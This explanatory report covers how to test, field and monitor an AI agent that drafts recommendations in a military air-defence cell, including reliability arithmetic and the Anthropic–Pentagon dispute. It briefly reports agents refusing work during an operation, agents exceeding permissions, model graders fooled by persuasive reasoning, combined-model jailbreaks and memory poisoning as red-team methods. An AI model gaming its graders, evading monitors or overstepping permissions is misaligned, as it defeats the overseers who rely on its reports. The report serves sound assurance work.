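There is little official guidance on how to test an air-defence agent. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the American rules for operational tests of AI, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions. But as issued, it does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models. It focuses on older systems that learn from labelled examples, and the department said it would update the manual once test procedures for newer kinds of AI had matured.

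Several of its rules would still suit an agent. Testers must hold an independent set of data that the developers never see, including unfamiliar cases and faulty inputs. They must also evaluate the model within the whole system, with its operators, and count how often it does something unintended. A buyer can write these rules into the contract.

Two U.S. Department of Defense guidebooks cover developmental testing, which engineers do while they are still building a system. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI in general. The other (Department of Defense, 2025), finished that September, covers autonomous systems and reviews Directive 3000.09 among the policies that apply to them. On its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the department's office responsible for this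 testing describes the methods and tools as "still emerging."

British policy does not have this gap because the 2024 publication on dependable AI also applies to agents that only make recommendations. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 Ministry of Defence definition of test and evaluation as collecting and analysing evidence to understand systems, improve them, and assure that they are safe and fit for purpose. This definition is broad enough to cover both agents and tanks, but it does not specify how testing an agent should differ from testing a tank.

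The buyer may also have to organise much of the testing. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write in War on the Rocks that it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match.

### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues studied why established test methods fit agents poorly. They screened 26 public documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. From the descriptions, they inferred what each method assumes about the system under test, and grouped the resulting eight assumptions into four categories. The examples in the last column apply these assumptions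 to the air-defence cell.

| Group | What testers assume | How the agent could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two drafts look alike but rest on different checks |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to query |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and databases stay the same | The cell connects a new radar after the tests |
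| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | Notes from one case influence the next |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory builds up under the same version number |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent starts to favour speed over careful identification |
| Composability | Parts behave in the whole system as they did alone | One agent's summary becomes another agent's evidence |
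| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Drafts arrive faster than the duty officer can check them |

Testers normally sort behaviour into classes so that they don't have to test everything. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes two changes to units' tasks. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other moves the unit that protects the main force, an hour before that force is committed. Because both changes reassign a unit, a conventional tester might put them in one class and examine only the harmless one.

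They argue that agents mainly weaken the reasoning from test results to how a system will behave in service. A supplier can therefore run every required test, report the results honestly, and still give the buyer little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

### Declaring the operating envelope

Before testing, the buyer should write down the operating envelope, meaning the roles, conditions and permissions within which the agent will be tested and used. For the air-defence cell, the envelope could limit the agent to drafting recommendations for one duty officer, with no more than 40 aircraft on the screen and both radars working. It could also set a maximum age for the flight-plan data and let the agent change only its own case file. The buyer should also specify the exact model, instructions, tools and starting memory in the envelope.

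Ordinary software should be able to measure most of these conditions, so that the orchestrator can hand cases to a person when a condition no longer holds. A maximum of 40 aircraft is specific enough to measure, but "normal traffic" is too vague.

Developers of self-driving cars do something similar when they declare the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle and then draw test scenarios from that declaration. Richard and colleagues think the approach could work for command and control but see two obstacles. Military conditions are harder to describe in advance than road conditions, and an enemy will try to create conditions outside the description. The cell can declare how the agent should respond to the loss of a radar, for example, but the enemy may use a deception that nobody thought to include.

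### Acceptable results and acceptable paths

For each scenario, testers should write down which results are acceptable and how the agent may reach them, so that a lucky answer doesn't count as a success.

Rules about the steps an agent takes can be short. For example, the agent must not propose the label "hostile" until the flight-plan database and the second sensor have both responded. It must record "no answer" for a sensor that does not respond, and it must not retry a query more than twice. A program can check the log of each run against such rules, even when the wording of the drafts varies.

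The orchestrator can also enforce some of these rules while the agent is working, by blocking a forbidden tool call before it takes effect. Where a rule can't be enforced so strictly, Richard and colleagues describe a "behavioural contract", which requires the agent to follow the rule with at least a stated probability. Both methods need a precise rule, because nobody can check in code whether an agent has "identified the aircraft carefully".

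### Judging a plan that has no correct answer

Step four is easy to check because the agent either finds the right flight plan or doesn't. Step seven is harder because the agent lists options, and two experienced officers might reasonably prefer different lists. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever tells a tester if an output is right.

Testers have three partial solutions. They can set minimum requirements, such as that every list include a radio call when time allows, though a poor plan can meet them all. They can have specialists review every step, which finds hidden mistakes but takes a lot of expert time. They can also compare pairs of runs, which may show that one plan is better without showing that either is good enough. For the cell, several officers could grade the same drafts separately, without knowing whether staff or the agent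 wrote them. If their grades differed widely, the test couldn't support a precise pass rate for that step.

A language model can grade thousands of runs at much lower cost. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, a model that gathered its own evidence came close to human reliability on software tasks. But in the first expert-annotated benchmark of such judges, no judge did well on every type of task. Judges have also changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the grading instructions without changing the meaning. In another study, the rate of wrong passes rose by up to 90% when researchers altered the agent's written reasoning but not its actions. The air-defence agent might therefore get a better grade for describing its checks persuasively.

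Richard and colleagues conclude that model judges suit exploration and sorting, and that testers must validate a judge before relying on it. Validating a judge means giving it runs that experts have already graded, including real failures by the agent, and counting how many failures it misses. Testers should repeat this whenever the judge's model or instructions change.

### Building the scenarios

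The cell needs two sets of scenarios, one to estimate how often the agent will fail on an ordinary day and one to look for faults. Testers can draw the first set at random from the cell's recorded traffic. That sample will contain few rare combinations, such as a medical helicopter with a broken transponder during a radar failure, so they should build the second set to include them. They should keep the two sets of results separate, because the failure rate on deliberately hard cases isn't the daily failure rate.

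Six conditions with three possible values each make 729 combinations. Testers can cover every pair of values in fewer than 20 well-chosen scenarios, which works if most failures depend on only one or two conditions. Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has confirmed this failure pattern for agents.

Some scenarios should mention a call sign or airfield that doesn't exist, and the agent should report that it found nothing. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers about non-existent things up to 94% of the time. If the agent will keep notes in service, other scenarios should start with a week of notes, some of them wrong.

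The manual's rule that developers must not see the test data is harder to apply to a language model, whose supplier may not know everything it was trained on. The model is less likely to have been trained on recent recordings from the cell than on published examples, but the buyer needs the right to use the recordings. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts don't secure the rights. If a contract doesn't secure the rights for testing either, testers could be left dependent on the supplier's examples.

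### How many failure-free runs a claim needs

If an agent completes a task correctly with probability R, and runs are independent, it will complete n runs without a failure with probability R^n. A tester who wants confidence C must choose n so that an agent with exactly that reliability would pass by luck with a probability of no more than 1 − C:

R^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of failure-free runs:

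n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, applies a model of repeated trials to aircraft control and similar systems. The same model gives the number of test runs an agent needs. To show 99% reliability at 95% confidence, the agent must complete 299 runs without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is 298.07. If testers see one failure, they need 473 runs in total to support the same claim.

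| Claim | Runs with no failure, 95% confidence | Runs with no failure, 99% confidence | Runs with one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 99% reliable | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| At least 99.9% reliable | 2,995 | 4,603 | About 4,740 |
| At most 1 hazardous failure in 15,000 | About 45,000 | About 69,000 | About 71,000 |

The 95% confidence level means an agent with only 99% reliability would pass the 299-run test about one time in 20. It doesn't mean an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

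The supplier needs an agent considerably more reliable than the 99% requirement. An agent with 99.5% reliability meets that requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent must fail no more than about once in 2,800 runs. A larger test that allows several failures is less likely to reject a good agent, but it costs more.

Testers should choose the rule for passing before they start. If they plan 299 runs and extend the test to 473 only when they see a failure, an agent with 99% reliability gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing by luck rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the supplier changes the agent after the failure, the count should start again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that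 there is no limit to how much worse it could make the software.

The 45,000 runs for the hazard target equal 90 days of the cell's traffic. At 80 seconds each, they would take about ten hours on 100 copies of the agent. But a specialist who spent ten minutes judging each run would need 7,500 hours, or about four working years.

Much of that judging can be automatic if the recorded tracks include what each aircraft turned out to be. A simple program can then flag every draft that moves towards force against a civil or friendly aircraft, and people need to read only those. But if the program catches only 90% of hazardous drafts, the agent needs about 50,000 clean runs, not 45,000. By the same formula, a program tested on 29 known hazardous drafts must catch all 29 to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of such drafts.

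### Correlated runs, unrepresentative scenarios and later changes

The formula assumes independent runs. Suppose testers reach 300 runs by giving the agent 30 scenarios ten times each. If it always succeeds or always fails on a given scenario, the repeats add nothing, and 30 clean scenarios support a claim of only 90.5% reliability. In less extreme cases, a common approximation for the number of independent runs is

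n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, enough to support a claim of roughly 95%.

Repeated runs are still necessary to measure run-to-run variation. Richard and colleagues recommend keeping the model, tools and initial memory fixed across these runs and recording every step. The cell could run 299 different tracks once each to test the reliability claim, and 30 others ten times each to measure variation.

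If the agent keeps its memory through a watch, tracks within that watch aren't independent either, because one wrong note in its memory could cause errors on 50 of them. Testers would then have to either count each watch as one run or reset the memory before each track, which isn't how the agent will work in service.

The test scenarios must also resemble the agent's actual work. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that engineers had no way to use a figure measured in one environment to calculate the figure for another. Passing every test on summer traffic over a quiet coast wouldn't support a claim about a crowded border in winter. The buyer needs to count failure-free runs separately for each condition that has its own reliability target. Four conditions with a 99% target would need 299 runs each, or 1,196 in all.

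Finally, the result applies only to the version tested. If testers keep the scenarios and automatic checks ready, they can quickly repeat most of the work when the supplier changes the agent. They also have to test the agent again in service to catch unannounced changes.

### The limit on proving very high reliability

Civil aviation engineers faced a harder version of this problem. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A tester running one copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still mean an expected wait of 114 years.

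Finding and fixing faults is too slow a way to reach very high reliability, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and later repairs bring smaller and smaller gains. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell steeply as engineers removed its first few faults. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in tests of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

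The cell's hazard target is much easier. At 500 tracks a day, one hazardous recommendation in 15,000 tracks is one every 720 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability. But a limit on fatal accidents over the agent's whole service life can require a much stricter target. To show a failure rate of one in ten million per report, the agent would need about 30 million failure-free runs. Those runs would take 100 copies of the agent around nine months, not counting the time needed to judge the results.

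Littlewood and Strigini show that if we know nothing else about a program, and it has run for some time without failing, it has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. By their formula, an agent that has completed 45,000 realistic test tracks without a hazardous recommendation has a 75% chance of making none over the 15,000 tracks it handles in its first month in the field.

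A supplier can offer other evidence, such as a good record with earlier products. If all five of a company's previous agents met their targets and we have no other information, a similar calculation gives the sixth a 6 in 7 chance (86%) of meeting its target. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence increases confidence, but not enough to support the reliability figures used in aviation.

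Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They judged that their basic message still held, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. In such tests, doubts about the simulator and about how testers judge the results matter more than the number of runs. They also objected to readers who had credited them with setting a fixed numerical limit on what a tester can show, which depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

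Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory Dstl, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require a reliability figure, and a project that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. The argument applies well to the air-defence agent because the cell has the resources to test the 99% and 99.9% claims, and probably the hazard claim too if it can automate most of the judging.

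### Injecting faults and deception

Testers can check how the agent handles a bad source by inserting one error at a time, such as a plausible but false radar position, a flight plan filed under local time, or a note that presents last week's guess as an observation. Under the single-failure rule borrowed from aviation, the agent fails the test if any one of these errors alone leads it to recommend engaging.

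When several agents share the work, testers should also insert errors in the messages between them. Richard and colleagues suggest a checklist of the 14 kinds of failure that Cemri's group identified. Testers can then measure how many hand-offs an error survives and whether the agents state it with more certainty by the end. Recording every outside response during a run also helps, because engineers can then replay the run with one item changed at a time to find which one caused the failure.

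Testing against deception needs testers who adapt, as the attacks on published defences showed. They should be free to change their methods after each attempt, plant text in reports and flight plans, and try to corrupt the agent's memory. They should also attack the assembled system as well as its parts. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who used them together got unsafe outputs 43% of the time. The experiment did not test a military system, and the attacker chose how to combine the models, so the cell's figure could be very different.

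These attacks don't produce a failure probability, such as 1 in 15,000, because nobody knows how often an enemy will try each one. The report should instead give the results along with the access, time and number of attempts the team had. For example, it is useful evidence that three specialists spent two weeks attacking the agent without getting a hazardous recommendation. Testers should also keep the whole exercise on an isolated network, given what happened in AISI's cyber tests.

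### Testing the agent with its operators

In the last tests, duty officers use the complete system. These tests should measure how often the officers accept hazardous drafts, reject sound ones and run out of time. The American manual also lists workload and ease of use as measures, and allows for measurements of the operators' mental and physical state.

The catch rate is hard to measure because dangerous drafts should be rare. If one draft in 1,500 is dangerous, officers would have to read about 43,500 drafts, or 87 days of work, to see the 29 dangerous ones needed to support a 90% catch rate. Testers will have to plant errors more often than that, but officers who expect errors will probably be more alert than they would be in service. Testers could estimate the difference by planting an error in one of every 20 drafts for one group of officers, one of every 100 for a second and one of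 every 500 for a third. If the catch rate falls as errors become rarer, the rate in service will probably be lower than in any of the three groups.

The 29 drafts should also be spread over many officers, because a perfect score from one careful person is little evidence of how the rest of the cell would perform. The test should run at the end of a watch as well as the start, and give officers as many tracks as they would face under attack.

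Richard and colleagues did not assess methods for testing how well people supervise an agent. Evidence on supervision requires experiments with people, which the documents they reviewed did not cover, and they call this the largest remaining gap. They also say that testers must measure the agent's behaviour first, because nobody can tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much without knowing how well it performs.

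### Writing the assurance case

An assurance case brings the results together by setting out a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. British defence contractors already know this format because Defence Standard 00-056 requires a safety case with much the same structure.

Richard and colleagues derived ten claims that such a case could include about an agent. These claims cover only the assumptions about specifiability, stability and composability.

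| Group | What the case would claim | One kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | The agent is trusted only for a stated role and setting | Scenarios drawn from the operating envelope |
| Specifiability | Testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good result | Reviews of each step |
| Specifiability | Software checks high-consequence actions before they take effect | Rules enforced at each tool call |
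| Stability | Testers can tell changed behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs under fixed conditions |
| Stability | They can find the cause and judge whether the change was justified | Replays with one memory item altered |
| Stability | Corrections reach everything that depends on them in time | Tests that withdraw a label and trace its effects |
| Composability | Testers have confirmed the results for the parts in the whole system | Tests of the assembly with different designs |
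| Composability | They can observe what passes between agents | Deliberately altered messages |
| Composability | They can trace failures and measure how errors spread | Faults inserted at hand-offs |
| Composability | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the assembly | Monitoring of combined behaviour |

Their main conclusion is that the documented methods can't support a broad claim about how a whole agent system will behave, but newer methods could support narrower claims if they mature. "The agent is safe for air defence" is too broad to test. A narrow enough claim would be that a named version correctly completes at least 99% of ordinary tracks when both radars are working and no more than 40 aircraft are on the screen. The evidence could be 299 randomly chosen tracks completed without a failure. Whoever makes the claim would then have to explain why those tracks resemble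 the cell's work, why the runs were independent, who judged them, and why nothing relevant has changed since.

The hazard claim and each kind of deception would need separate evidence. Some uncertainty will remain after this work. Richard and colleagues propose making a named person responsible for that uncertainty and giving the evidence an expiry date, so that approval to field the agent lapses unless somebody renews it.

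The researchers acknowledge limits to their findings. They relied on public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Official documents also leave out much of what experienced testers do in practice. Most importantly, they inferred from descriptions of agents and test methods that agents strain the eight assumptions, and ran no experiments to confirm it. Other researchers have measured some of this strain, notably the variation between repeated runs in the Princeton tests, but not in a military command system. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints, and none has been validated in command and control. A buyer should therefore test a remedy before relying on it. To test a monitor that detects changes in behaviour, for example, the buyer could deliberately change the agent and check whether the monitor detects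 it.

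## Bringing agents into service within limits

An agent that does not meet the hazard target may still be good enough for part of the job. The buyer can give it the steps where its mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and leave the rest to conventional software or people. Those limits have to hold in service as the agent's memory fills up, the supplier releases new models and the enemy adapts.

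### Choosing the agent's role

Whether a step suits an agent depends on how severe its errors could be, whether staff can undo them, how much time there is to check the answer, and how easy the answer is to verify. Ease of verification can matter more than severity, so a step with dangerous errors may suit an agent if a program can confirm every answer. An agent is a poor choice even for a step with harmless errors if checking its work takes longer than doing the step by hand. The air-defence cell could reasonably divide its steps as follows.

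| Step | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take in the report | Agent | Reports arrive as free text, and software can confirm that each extracted value appears in the original |
| 2. Query sensors | Conventional software | The list of queries is short and fixed, and code records "no answer" the same way every time |
| 3. Match tracks | Conventional software, with close calls going to a person | Positions, speeds and times are numbers, and a wrong match spoils every later check |
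| 4. Check flight plans and friend-or-foe replies | Conventional software, with the agent suggesting near matches | An exact lookup needs no judgement, but a mistyped call sign may |
| 5. Check protected status and rules of engagement | Software searches the lists and a person applies the rules | Applying the rules is a legal judgement |
| 6. Propose an identity | Software for aircraft that pass every civil check, a person for the others | The worst errors start here, and nobody can verify the answer quickly |
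| 7. List options | Agent, from a fixed menu | The officer can add a missing option, and software always inserts the radio call |
| 8. Check availability and airspace conflicts | Conventional software | Launcher modes and aircraft positions are already data |
| 9. Draft the recommendation | Agent | Software copies in the facts, and the officer reads the draft before acting |
| 10. Update the picture | A person confirms and software writes | Other units may act on a wrong label before anyone withdraws it |

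The agent keeps three of the ten steps. At 99% reliability on each, its own mistakes would spoil about 3% of tracks, or 15 a day, compared with 48 a day if it did all ten. Most of the gain comes from moving steps to conventional software, which can be far more reliable than 99% on an exact lookup. Giving a step to a person may not reduce errors, since safety engineers assume that people get even routine tasks wrong about 2% of the time. Step six still goes to a person because duty officers in different cells are less likely than copies of one agent to fail together.

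One officer can't identify 500 aircraft a day with much care. But if 450 of them match a flight plan, answer the electronic query and follow the planned route, software can label them civil by a fixed rule. The staff then have 50 left to identify, or about one every half hour. An attacker who imitated an airliner well enough would be labeled civil too, so somebody still has to monitor all the traffic.

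At step four, the agent can suggest that an unknown aircraft is a delayed flight with a mistyped call sign, but it can't cancel a match that software has found. A person confirms each suggestion, because a wrong one could hide an attacker.

Early on, agents may be most useful in roles where they can only give staff a reason to look again. For example, an agent could only search for newer records about a site, which might have helped in Minab. But staff would learn to ignore an agent's objections if too many were false. If an agent wrongly objects on 2% of tracks, staff would get ten false objections a day in normal traffic, which is probably tolerable, and 40 a day in a crisis, which may not be.

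Writing out the steps may also show that the cell needs better data more than it needs an agent. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration*, Colonel Richard Becker of Army intelligence says an agent without context or data is "like a three-year-old kid". Jesus Caban of the Defense Health Agency warns that automating a bad process does not fix it.

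### Design limits and what they cost

The simplest limit is to restrict what the agent can access. In the cell, it could read a few databases and write only in its own case file. But if a useful new source appears halfway through a crisis, the agent can't use it until somebody approves the change. Richard and colleagues describe a compromise in which engineers freeze the parts of a system that act and let only its memory adapt.

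Within those permissions, fixed rules can block a bad action before it takes effect. In one design that Richard and colleagues review, engineers write an explicit policy for what the agent may do and prove, before fielding, that the policy has the properties they want. In service, a program only has to compare each proposed action with the policy, which is much less work than a new proof. The comparison still takes time. If it adds half a second to each of 20 tool calls, a duty officer who had 40 seconds to read the draft now has 30. A specialist the researchers interviewed described a similar trade-off between speed, accuracy and cost when a second model does the checking.

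Structured hand-offs use a form instead of free text to pass information between agents, or between an agent and a person. Each entry gives a value, its source and time, whether it was observed or inferred, and who authorised the next step. If a recommendation turns out to be wrong, investigators can trace it back through these entries. But the form has no field for recording that a pilot sounded confused, so the original report should go with it. A separate program can also check each form on arrival and reject an impossible height, such as 900,000 feet, but it won't detect a plausible height that belongs to another aircraft.

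Detecting that second error requires independent data, such as from a call to civil air traffic control, which takes staff time the cell may not have. Independence also matters across cells. Richard and colleagues warn that fleets built on one or two underlying models can fail together, in ways that tests of a single system can't reveal, and they suggest buying from several suppliers. A second supplier requires a second full set of tests, a large expense for a buyer who can barely afford the first.

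The agent should also stop when it is uncertain. Its stated confidence is a weak trigger, because some recent models' confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones in the Princeton tests. Measurable conditions are safer, such as a sensor that doesn't respond, a record past its maximum age or two tracks that fit equally well. If the agent hands over 10% of cases, the staff get 50 extra cases a day. These won't arrive evenly, because an enemy who jams one radar can trigger the same condition on every track at once.

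When that happens, the staff need a manual fallback. Richard and colleagues cite research finding that more automation improves routine performance but makes recovery worse when the automation fails. People who only monitor a system notice failures later and need time to work out what is happening. In studies of people supervising remote vehicles and similar systems, the time available often predicted a successful takeover better than experience did.

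Staff have to practise working without the agent. If they work one watch in ten by hand, the cell gives up about a tenth of the time the agent saves. The cell also has to keep more staff than it needs when everything works. If the agent lets the cell take on 2,000 tracks a day and the staff can handle only 500 without it, they need a practised way of choosing which tracks to drop.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Beyond the algorithm* raises the question of how agents will communicate when an enemy degrades the network. An agent that runs on distant servers could become unreachable in the first minutes of an attack. A smaller model on local hardware might take over, but the buyer would have to test it as a separate agent.

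The Pentagon has already faced the loss of a supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that defence leaders were alarmed to realise how indispensable Anthropic had become. On 27 February, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. The Iran campaign began the next day, while Claude was built into Maven. *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* (Jain, 2026) reports that by May, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was calling it irresponsible to rely on a single partner.

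### Fielding in stages

Richard and colleagues include staged fielding among the kinds of evidence an organisation can gather only in service. The cell could field in four stages, with the authority writing down the conditions for stopping before the first stage.

| Stage | Evidence needed to start | What to measure | When to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running beside the staff | This version has passed its tests, and its access is read-only | Disagreements with the staff, hazardous drafts, cases handed over | The agent tries to exceed its permissions, or makes more hazardous drafts than the limit allows |
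| Exercises | At least 30 days beside the staff, some of them busy | Bad drafts officers catch, sound drafts they reject, time to take over | Officers catch fewer bad drafts than the target assumes, or take over too slowly |
| Supervised use in one role | Exercise results for every watch team, and a named owner of the risk | Rejections and their reasons, blocked tool calls, errors in random audits | An officer accepts a hazardous draft, or the agent commits a scope violation |
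| Extension | 90 days of supervised use, and a new period beside the staff in the new conditions | The same measures, separately for each cell and condition | Any earlier trigger, or the same serious fault in two cells |

In the first stage, the agent receives live reports and writes drafts that nobody on watch can see. It processes 15,000 tracks in thirty days. If it makes no hazardous recommendations in that time, and the tracks are independent, testers can be 95% confident that it makes fewer than about 1 per 5,000 tracks. That upper bound is still three times the limit, but it is based on the cell's own traffic.

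Somebody has to review the cases where the agent and the staff disagree. If they disagree on 5% of tracks, reviewing each disagreement for ten minutes takes about four hours a day. Reviewers should also examine a few random cases where the two agree, because both may be wrong. This stage can't show the results of actions that the agent recommended but the staff didn't take. For example, if the agent recommends a radio call that the officer never made, nobody finds out what the pilot would have answered.

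Exercises show how officers use the drafts. The scenarios should include crowded skies, planted errors and a moment when the instructor switches the agent off without warning. Ordinary users can also help find faults. Caban said at the same event that his agency had asked 200 health-care providers to try to break its AI systems.

Supervised use should begin with one cell and one narrow job, such as taking in reports during quiet hours. Approval rates are a poor measure at this stage because, as Richard and colleagues point out, they rise both when the system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit. Audits of accepted drafts and officers' reasons for rejecting others are more informative.

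A rule that suspended an agent at its first hazardous recommendation would keep stopping acceptable agents, because even an agent that exactly meets the limit will make one in most months. Suppose the authority instead investigates the first and suspends the agent at the third within 30 days. If errors are independent, an agent at the limit has an 8% chance of suspension in any month, while one that makes them five times as often has an 88% chance. Because the worse agent would still make three hazardous recommendations before this rule suspended it, the authority should suspend an agent at once if an officer accepts even one.

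Extending an agent's use means changing one thing at a time, such as the number of aircraft, the time of day or the cell. New versions should also go to one cell first, so that a faulty update doesn't affect every cell at once. The person who can suspend the agent should not be the manager whose project depends on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, observes that programmes gain supporters once buying starts and that forces come to depend on what they have fielded. Suspending an agent therefore gets harder over time, unless staff can still do the job without it.

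### Detecting changes and retesting

A contract can require notice of model updates, but changes in an agent's memory come without notice. To find them, a program can measure, for example, how often the agent hands cases over or how many queries it makes per track, and compare each week with a baseline. Richard and colleagues cite a monitor of this kind that detected drifting goals, safety violations and two other faults faster than fixed thresholds did. But if the baseline adjusts to recent behaviour, the monitor may miss a slow change.

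A frozen reference copy avoids that problem. The cell keeps a copy of the agent as the authority approved it, with the same model, settings and starting memory, and regularly runs it on a sample of the inputs that the fielded agent received. Suppose the cell replays 50 tracks a day, or 1,500 a month, and two runs of the frozen copy normally reach different recommendations on 4% of tracks. The fielded agent should then differ from the copy on about 60 tracks a month, give or take 15, so a difference on 100 would mean that something has changed.

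When the fielded agent and its frozen copy differ, the comparison can't establish which is right, since the fielded agent may have learned something useful about a faulty radar. Agreement between them is no evidence that either is correct, because they share every fault they started with. If the frozen copy queries a source that the fielded agent skipped, the recording won't contain the answer. The contract also needs to require the supplier to keep the old model available, because the supplier may otherwise withdraw it.

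Correcting a changed memory is difficult. Richard and colleagues report that an old entry and its correction can both remain in memory, with nothing to mark which one is authoritative. Restoring an earlier snapshot removes the error, but it also removes all the valid information the agent has stored since.

How much to retest depends on how much of the old evidence a change leaves valid, and screening rules can sort changes on that basis in advance. A new language model should trigger the full set of tests. A new radar feed should trigger tests of the steps that use it and of a sample of complete tasks. If the cell adds an agent to a group, the whole group needs retesting, because work cited by Richard and colleagues shows that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe group. The authority could approve some small changes beforehand, such as adding an airfield to a database, as American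 regulators do for certain updates to medical devices. Drift beyond an agreed limit should trigger new tests even if nobody has declared a change.

Evidence should also expire when operating conditions change, even if the agent has not. The cell might accept results from ordinary traffic for 90 days, or until fighting starts if that happens sooner, because the enemy will then choose some of the inputs. If the 90 days run out during an attack, switching the agent off in the middle of a case could be worse than keeping it running. The agent could instead move to a narrower role, such as taking in reports, unless a named official signs an extension.

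That official should be the person who decided to field the agent, at the level of authority the department's safety standard requires for the risk. The duty officer is responsible for how he reviews a draft, but he can't change the agent's error rate or choose its model. The supplier knows the model best and should have to report known faults and planned changes, but it can't accept a risk to airline passengers on a government's behalf.

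### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed publicly over which roles are acceptable. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that select and engage targets without any human involvement. He wrote that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" for this use. He accepted partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to defence. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability. He objected to mass domestic surveillance as well, mainly on civil liberties grounds.

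Amodei gave no error rate and named no test, but his conclusion is consistent with the public evidence, since no published result shows a general-purpose agent meeting even the cell's limits, which assume that a person decides. In its reply to him, the Department offered no evidence that the models are reliable enough. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Fortune, 2026). When Agent Network launched in June, CDO Magazine quoted its leader, Cameron Stanley, on "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

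On paper, the two sides nearly agreed on what AI should do today but disagreed sharply about who sets the limit. The Department has a fair point that a supplier doesn't know the operation or carry responsibility for it. But "lawful" is a weak standard of reliability, because neither the law nor the directive sets a numerical reliability requirement, so a lawful use can still fail too often.

The parties also disagree about what Anthropic's terms allow. Michael told Pirate Wires that an earlier contract barred staff from planning missile or bomb strikes with Claude. On 20 November he said on CNBC that the company's terms rule out "battlefield management applications", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Yet Amodei listed operational planning among Claude's existing uses, and Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*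 that it supported every lawful national security use apart from the two exceptions. Anthropic may have dropped older restrictions during the talks, though Michael was still speaking in the present tense nine months later. The air-defence agent does battle management, so a buyer should read the terms for the model inside a contractor's product before testing that product.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the Department's contracts, and that the company would go to court. Kelley reported in August, in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026), that a California judge had found one designation to be unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, a federal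 appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The appeals court found it reasonable for the Department to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates.

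In the cell, a refusal would leave a case unfinished, much as a sensor that stops reporting does. Testers can count refusals before the agent enters service, and the manual fallback covers the ones they miss. Updates are a problem with any supplier, but a buyer can limit the problem by running a fixed copy on its own servers and installing only updates it has tested.

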